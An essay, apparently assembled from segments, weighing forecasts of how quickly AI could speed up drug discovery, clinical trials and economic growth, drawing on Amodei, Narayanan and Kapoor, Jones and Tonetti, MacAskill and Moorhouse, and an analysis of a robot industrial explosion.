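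Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro, thinks most of AI's visible progress has come in designing molecules against known targets, and that researchers often have the wrong target. About a quarter of the drug and target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Another drug for one of these targets may be easy to design, but researchers learn little from it about which other targets matter.

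More drug candidates can also mean longer queues. *Uneven Frontiers*, from the investment firm a16z, reports that the number of drugs in development has roughly doubled while approvals have stayed near 50 a year. Some of that gap is a time lag, since drugs approved now entered trials about a decade ago. But candidates also compete for the same patients, hospitals and money. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase 2 to a toll booth with a single slow lane, where a faster car gets through no sooner than a slower one.

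AI might also help with the trials themselves. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes firms that simulate trials in the hope of spotting failures before anyone pays for a real one. When a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy missed its goal in a late-stage trial in 2026, the company lost $30 billion in market value. To be convincing, the simulation firms would need a record of predictions published before the results came in, including predictions of failure for drugs that everyone else expected to work.

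### When the laboratory falls behind

Computation can also get ahead of experiments long before a drug exists. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that scientists use to edit genes. Together, the copies did almost 20,000 hours of work, or nearly ten years for one person working 40 hours a week. CNN reported in early October that nobody yet knew what the system does.

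To find out, biologists have to make the enzymes, put them into cells and watch what happens. If one round took a month, the agents could finish another 34 searches before the first result came back. Credit for the discovery is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, though he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

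Automation speeds up laboratory work. In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture of catalysts six times as active as the one it started with. The robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours, so much of the gain came from running the laboratory at night, when it would otherwise have been closed. The rest came from an algorithm that chose each experiment based on earlier results.

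In early 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed more than 36,000 different reactions, and the best of them cut the cost of the protein by 40%. The laboratory tested them in a handful of rounds by running thousands of small reactions side by side. This raised throughput, but each round still took as long as the chemistry and measurements needed. A trial of a dementia drug can't use this method, because each round lasts years and the experiments are done on people.

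### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. The first four strongly constrain medicine. Experiments have to wait for cells and animals to grow, clean data are scarce, thousands of processes in the body interfere with one another, and trials have to follow the law.

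He nevertheless predicts that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That tenfold gain only matches the lowest speed he imagines for such an AI, with no further gain from its many copies or greater intelligence. He is very sceptical that a century's progress could happen in one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. But he is open to a thousand years' progress in 5 to 10, since many projects could run in parallel.

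His argument rests on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that he thinks drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as gene editing, genome sequencing and better microscopes. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene editor. If a lack of insight caused the delay, more insight should produce such tools much faster.

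Shaywitz notes that drug companies have adopted one important advance after another, from genetically engineered proteins to genomics, with no obvious improvement in their overall productivity. Amodei hopes to multiply discoveries like these by ten. Productivity figures are based on approvals and spending, not on how much good each drug does, so they may miss part of the benefit. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a tenfold increase in such discoveries would produce a tenfold increase in cures.

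The forecast also depends on quick trials. Amodei allows about a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well, and "a few tries". Five to ten years is enough for several such tries in a row, but not for even one at BIO's average of 10.5 years. Much therefore depends on whether AI finds drugs with effects as clear as those of the COVID vaccines, for diseases where a trial can show results within months. This seems possible for an infection or an aggressive cancer. Preventing Alzheimer's disease is also on his list, but researchers would have to follow healthy people for years to test that, unless they had a reliable early sign. He also expects the human lifespan to double, but concedes in a footnote that it may not be possible to confirm this within the period.

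Amodei still starts the 5 to 10 years at the arrival of powerful AI, so the lack of approved AI drugs in 2026 doesn't count against his forecast. He repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and he says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that such AI is only a few years away.

People who develop drugs tend to be less hopeful. A speaker in Works in Progress' *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines* describes a view common in San Francisco, in which an AI doctor takes a few blood samples and prescribes seven daily pills that prevent ill health. The speaker says practising scientists more often think biology is too poorly understood, and too hard even to measure, for that. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, is optimistic about better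 drugs but "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases in the next ten years. Koller expects AI to transform human health eventually, but says most of the necessary facts about human biology are not in the data yet, so someone has to measure them.

This is Kelly's old complaint about thinkism, with better evidence. Amodei accepts more of it than his critics sometimes acknowledge. The AI he describes would direct experiments and invent instruments as well as read the literature.

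### Shortening the trials

Britain's RECOVERY trial is good evidence that institutions can move faster. It began enrolling hospital patients with COVID-19 in March 2020 and used simple rules, short forms and a single plan for testing several treatments at once. In under 100 days, it had shown from more than 6,000 patients that dexamethasone, a cheap existing steroid, reduced deaths among those who needed oxygen. The trial also benefited from plentiful patients and an outcome that came quickly, death within 28 days, neither of which organisers can arrange.

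Governments have begun to shorten some of the waits in ordinary times. The British government set a target of cutting the time to set up a commercial trial from about 250 days to 150 by March 2026. Saving 100 days before each of three phases would bring a drug to patients about ten months sooner. In the United States, the FDA aims to decide in about six months instead of ten for drugs with priority review, such as zasocitinib. Since 2025 it has also offered a few drugs a voucher for review in one or two months. Cutting review from BIO's figure of 1.3 years to two months would make the whole 10.5-year process about 1.1 times faster.

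Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that the industry needs regulatory reform as well as more data. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital expects AI to help mainly with statistics and paperwork, not with the hard part, which is opening a trial at hundreds or thousands of hospitals, negotiating with each one and enrolling patients. AI agents could draft the contracts and search medical records for people who qualify, but the hospitals' lawyers and the patients would still have to agree.

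Trials would save the most time by replacing a slow outcome with an early one, such as a blood test that predicts years in advance whether a patient's memory will decline. AI may well find candidates for such a test in existing data. But Shaywitz, who worked on these measures at Merck, warns that a regulator will want strong proof before accepting one in place of the outcome itself. That proof generally requires following patients long enough to record both. The company that pays for this work also gains little over its rivals, who can use the same test, so Shaywitz suggests that public funders and disease foundations may have to pay for it. Until the work is done for a given disease, its trials will last about as long as they do now.

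## The wider economy: adoption, regulation and growth

Every industry has delays, though medicine's are unusually long. Before a better AI model raises a country's output, someone has to build a product on it, customers have to buy the product, and their staff have to change how they work. Forecasts of how long this takes differ enormously. In one economic model, average incomes in 2040 are about 4% above their old trend, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). A critic of that model expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by then, fast enough to double in under three years.

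### Invention, application and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI, like electricity, to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of legal research. A new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an application, and adoption comes when law firms start using the tool in large numbers.

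*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote later, divides adoption further. Individuals have to learn to use a product, which they tend to do slowly but predictably. Organisations and laws may also have to change, which is much harder to predict because many people have to act together. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in not modernising it.

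Factory owners went through something similar with electricity. At first, many replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. They could not have learned how to do that from having a better motor. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

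Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. If the obstacles are outside the system, it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. The best test of their argument is therefore how quickly people adopt existing AI.

One of their own examples shows that people can be slow to change even a very small habit, but also that a better product can make the change unnecessary. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them, although they only had to select one from a menu. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began making the choice automatically. Similarly, an AI agent that can use a company's existing software, as a new employee would, might avoid much of the reorganising that electric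 motors required.

They also think extra speed helps little with some mental work. More computation gives a chess program a decisive advantage, but much of the uncertainty in forecasting an election comes from things nobody knows yet, so they expect trained people with simple tools to get close to the best possible forecast.

### Fast, but not infinitely fast

Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he saw "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast" among Anthropic's customers. A developer can install the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in minutes, but at a large company, lawyers and security staff must approve it, executives must decide that it is worth perhaps $50 million, and managers must plan its rollout to 3,000 developers. Large companies were adopting Claude Code faster than they usually adopt anything, but many months later than start-ups.

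His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suspected that people blame slow adoption for what AI can't do yet. Companies hire people all the time, although new employees take months to learn the job and may turn out badly. An AI can read a company's internal messages in minutes, and a company that finds one good copy can add more. Patel argued that if AI could do the work, it should be easier to take on than a person. This is a good objection, but the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because an AI that can't pick up an office's unwritten rules and an office that is slow to change would affect sales figures in much the same way.

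Amodei allows for the delay when planning Anthropic's spending. He thought AI at the level of a "country of geniuses" might arrive within a year or two, but that trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two, or conceivably five. A company has to order computing power a year or two ahead. If Anthropic committed to $1 trillion of computing a year and earned only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

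By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, then added another few billion in January 2026. Two more years of tenfold growth from about $10 billion a year would bring it to $1 trillion. Amodei didn't assume this would happen, since the size of GDP limits revenue, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026.

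Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be far more or far less than what they gain. It also includes sales to software companies that resell the AI inside their own products. Even $10 billion a year is only about 0.03% of the American economy, and the share is smaller if customers abroad are excluded.

Some forecasts for the whole economy are far more modest. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, the first estimate adds up to less than 1% more output from the same workers and equipment, and the second to about 7%.

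An AI company's sales can therefore grow tenfold in a year while national output barely changes. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, this could continue for decades, but on Amodei's it could last only a few years. If productivity showed no clear gain by about 2030, despite much more capable AI, Amodei's view would be hard to defend.

### Four-fifths of the work for free

Adoption delays affect how soon the gains arrive. According to the weak-link argument, even complete adoption of very fast AI would raise output by only a limited amount while some necessary work stays slow. Jones makes this argument while accepting that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises it.

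The modern version began with a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They treated the economy as a long list of necessary tasks that machines take over from people at a fixed pace. In their model, bottlenecks could hold growth down, but growth could explode if AI took over every task in production and research. In 2024 Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu added machines that get better at the tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti then made the pace of automation depend on new ideas, which come sooner as research is automated.

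Suppose necessary tasks that make up 20% of all costs can't be improved, while AI makes everything else free and instant. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output grows by a factor of

(1/0.2)^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With their preferred value of 0.3, output only doubles. With 0.5 it rises fivefold.

This calculation assumes that everyone stays in their old job. If all the costs that disappear are wages, and the people who earned them can do the remaining tasks as well as those already doing them, the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ) and the gains are much larger.

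| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Output if people stay in their old jobs | Output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 5× |
| 0.3 | 2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 5× | 25× |
| 0.75 | 125× | 625× |

With an elasticity of zero, the last column gives Amdahl's limit of five. The difference between the columns shows how much depends on people changing occupations. An accountant can't quickly retrain as an electrician when accounting becomes free, so an economy would probably begin near the middle column and take years to approach the last one.

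Jones and Tonetti use the same formula for narrower cases. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so an infinite supply of it would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. If half of all paid work (roughly all the mental work) could be done for free, output would rise by just under 20% with σ at 0.3. These are one-off gains that leave out any new inventions.

Their full model includes inventions and covers two scenarios. In one, machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. The table uses the figures Jones presented in May 2026, which are slightly higher than those in the March version of the paper.

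| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth in 2040 | just over 2% | 13% |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with the old trend | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Income per person in 2060, compared with the old trend | 1.15× | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

The second path starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7%, about twice the actual US rate in the following years. Its dates are therefore probably several years too early, even if its shape is right.

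Whether growth explodes depends on a number called Φ (phi), which measures how strongly new ideas feed back into output and further research. It plays much the same role as *r* does for AI research. Above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Below 1, it settles at

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. Jones and Tonetti get 2.06 for the computer path and 0.95 for the ordinary one. With population growing 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 eventually gives growth of 19% a year, though so slowly that in the March version it is still only 2.5% in 2075. An estimate this close to 1 could easily be on the wrong side of it.

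The historical data are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum rate at which machines outpaced people in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the model but expects the slow tasks to disappear sooner. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some jobs for decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires. After that, shortages of things like energy would limit growth, and the elasticity between human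 and machine tasks would hardly matter.

In the model, growth also explodes once machines can do everything, so the dispute is mainly about when that will happen. Bayesian Investor's date relies on extending AI's rapid progress on mental tasks, as measured by METR, to physical ones. That is a big step because, as Jones points out, self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005.

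### A century of technology in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI is more likely than not to produce a hundred years of technological progress in ten, even after allowing for experiments and equipment. The argument starts with how fast AI research effort could grow. The computing available to run AI was increasing about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit could do about ten times as much work as a year before. Together, these trends would multiply AI research effort by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

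Such growth matters little while AI does only a tiny share of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely that AI will match all human researchers combined within two decades. Total research effort would then start growing at the AI's rate. They give two scenarios for the ten years after that.

| | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI research effort per year | 5× | 25× |
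| Growth over ten years | 10 million× | 100 trillion× |
| Growth they think a century of progress needs | 600× | 600× |
| The same, with a generous allowance for experiments and equipment | 10,000× | 10,000× |

One of their headline figures is that AI effort grows 600 times faster than human effort, based on yearly increases of 2,400% and 4%. The ratio falls to 82 when measured by doubling time, which is about 11 weeks for AI effort and 18 years for human effort.

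The requirement of 600 is easier to check. At 4% a year, research effort grows about 50-fold in a century. Doing the same work in a decade takes ten times the effort at every stage, so by the end effort must be about 500 times its original level. If researchers duplicate each other's work so much that a tenfold pace takes a hundred times the effort, the requirement rises to about 5,000, which is still far below ten million.

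Tadepalli gave a lower estimate of how fast AI's efficiency at a fixed task grows, 2.5-fold a year rather than tenfold. Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in computing, this would increase effort 6.25-fold a year and about 90-million-fold in a decade, which is still above the cautious scenario.

The allowance for experiments is weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse round the basic requirement up to 1,000, then multiply it by ten to allow for experiments. That factor of ten is exactly right if ρ is zero in the formula for combining thinking with experiments. In that case, making progress ten times as fast with the same number of experiments takes a hundred times the thinking, compared with ten times if experiments didn't matter. But if ρ is −0.2, it takes about 810 times the thinking. If experiments limit progress to six times its old pace, no amount of thinking is enough, and a century of progress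 would take at least 17 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the number of experiments would grow, because people and later robots would have strong reasons to run more of them. They add that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. These replies are plausible, but they make the forecast depend on how quickly laboratories can expand as well as how quickly AI can think.

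They also argue that the slowest fields don't hold back the average, so a century of progress could happen even if medicine stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments advanced fast enough. That may be true of knowledge, but it doesn't follow for output, where Jones and Tonetti's weak links apply, because a farm or hospital can't substitute three centuries of progress in mathematics for a new machine. Both papers can therefore be right if technology advances very quickly for some years before incomes do.

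### Robots that build more robots

Economists who expect modest growth often point out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, regardless of what new technologies appeared. Hanson looked at a much longer record and estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, about every 900 years after they took up farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became roughly 280 times faster with the move to farming and roughly 60 times faster again with the move to industry. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

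This record shows that a steady growth rate can end, and that the past 150 years fall within only one of its three periods. It is poor evidence for how fast the next change would be, because there have been only two, the prehistoric figures are rough guesses, and farming and industry each took a long time to spread.

A more direct way to estimate the limit is to ask how fast factories could reproduce themselves. In the past, a company that bought more machines also needed more people to run them. If robots could do that work, they could mine the ore, make the parts and build more factories and robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses government tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. From these it calculates the fastest the whole system could grow with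 current manufacturing methods and no human workers.

| What the calculation includes | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Free labour, with factories running around the clock | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and chips | 10–11 months |
| More expensive mining and a switch away from fossil fuels | 12 months |
| Waits for equipment and buildings | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months |

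The cost of robots makes little difference because they would pay for themselves quickly. At $30 an hour, a robot that worked nearly all the time would do about $260,000 of work a year. If it cost $30,000 to make, it would earn that back in six weeks. Such robots still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2026. But if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as assumed, the second row would rise only to about a year and a half.

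Construction delays also matter less than one might expect. The table assumes an average wait of six months for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction because builders commit materials gradually. Four years of construction, longer than TSMC needed in Arizona, would mean an average wait of about two years. With that wait, the economy would double in about 17 months if people consumed none of the output and there were no extra mining or energy costs.

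However, the result applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. To reach that mix, machinery would have to grow from about 1% of output to 17%, and the transition would take several years. The estimate also leaves out the need for planning permission, which has already stopped some data centres. Permission would be harder to get for mines and steelworks that doubled in number every year or two.

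*The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that machines won't take over all the work. That is mostly right, but people could also prevent fast growth by refusing to allow it. Robots that could do all the work don't exist yet. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse described general-purpose robots as about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", although improving rapidly. AI that is very good at improving AI might help with their control software, but someone would still have to build and test the robots' hands.

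### Harms that spread without permission

Some of what AI makes possible doesn't need customers, regulators or builders, so people can't always count on slow adoption to give them time to adjust. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus and a vaccine, both of which AI could help design faster. Once someone releases the virus, it spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, transport it and inject it into one person at a time, with each person's consent.

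If infections double every five days, they grow about a million-fold in 100 days, unless people change their behaviour or too few people are left to infect. Moderna took two days to design its COVID-19 vaccine, so an AI that did it in a minute would have saved less than half the time infections take to double. If AI also cut the time needed to design a dangerous virus from years to weeks, faster thinking would help the attacker far more than the defender.

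Rules made for ordinary times add to the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because the law requires 15 days' notice of such meetings.

Jones finds a similar asymmetry in the weak-link model. Output grows substantially only after nearly every slow task has become faster, but disrupting a single necessary task can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman at programming could do little by itself to double a country's income, yet a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

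The asymmetry isn't universal. Chan and colleagues expect defence to keep pace with attack more easily in largely digital fields such as computer security, where AI can find and repair flaws as fast as it exploits them, though people still have to install the repairs. Attackers can also face physical delays, since someone who wants to release a biological virus must first obtain materials and make it. Some defences, such as better ventilation or stockpiles of masks, work against many viruses and can be ready before anyone knows which one is coming.

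Those defences take years to put in place at the ordinary pace of budgets and building work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest thinking of rapid technological change as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day while technology advanced at its usual speed. If the Cuban missile crisis had been compressed tenfold, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and the other participants would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.
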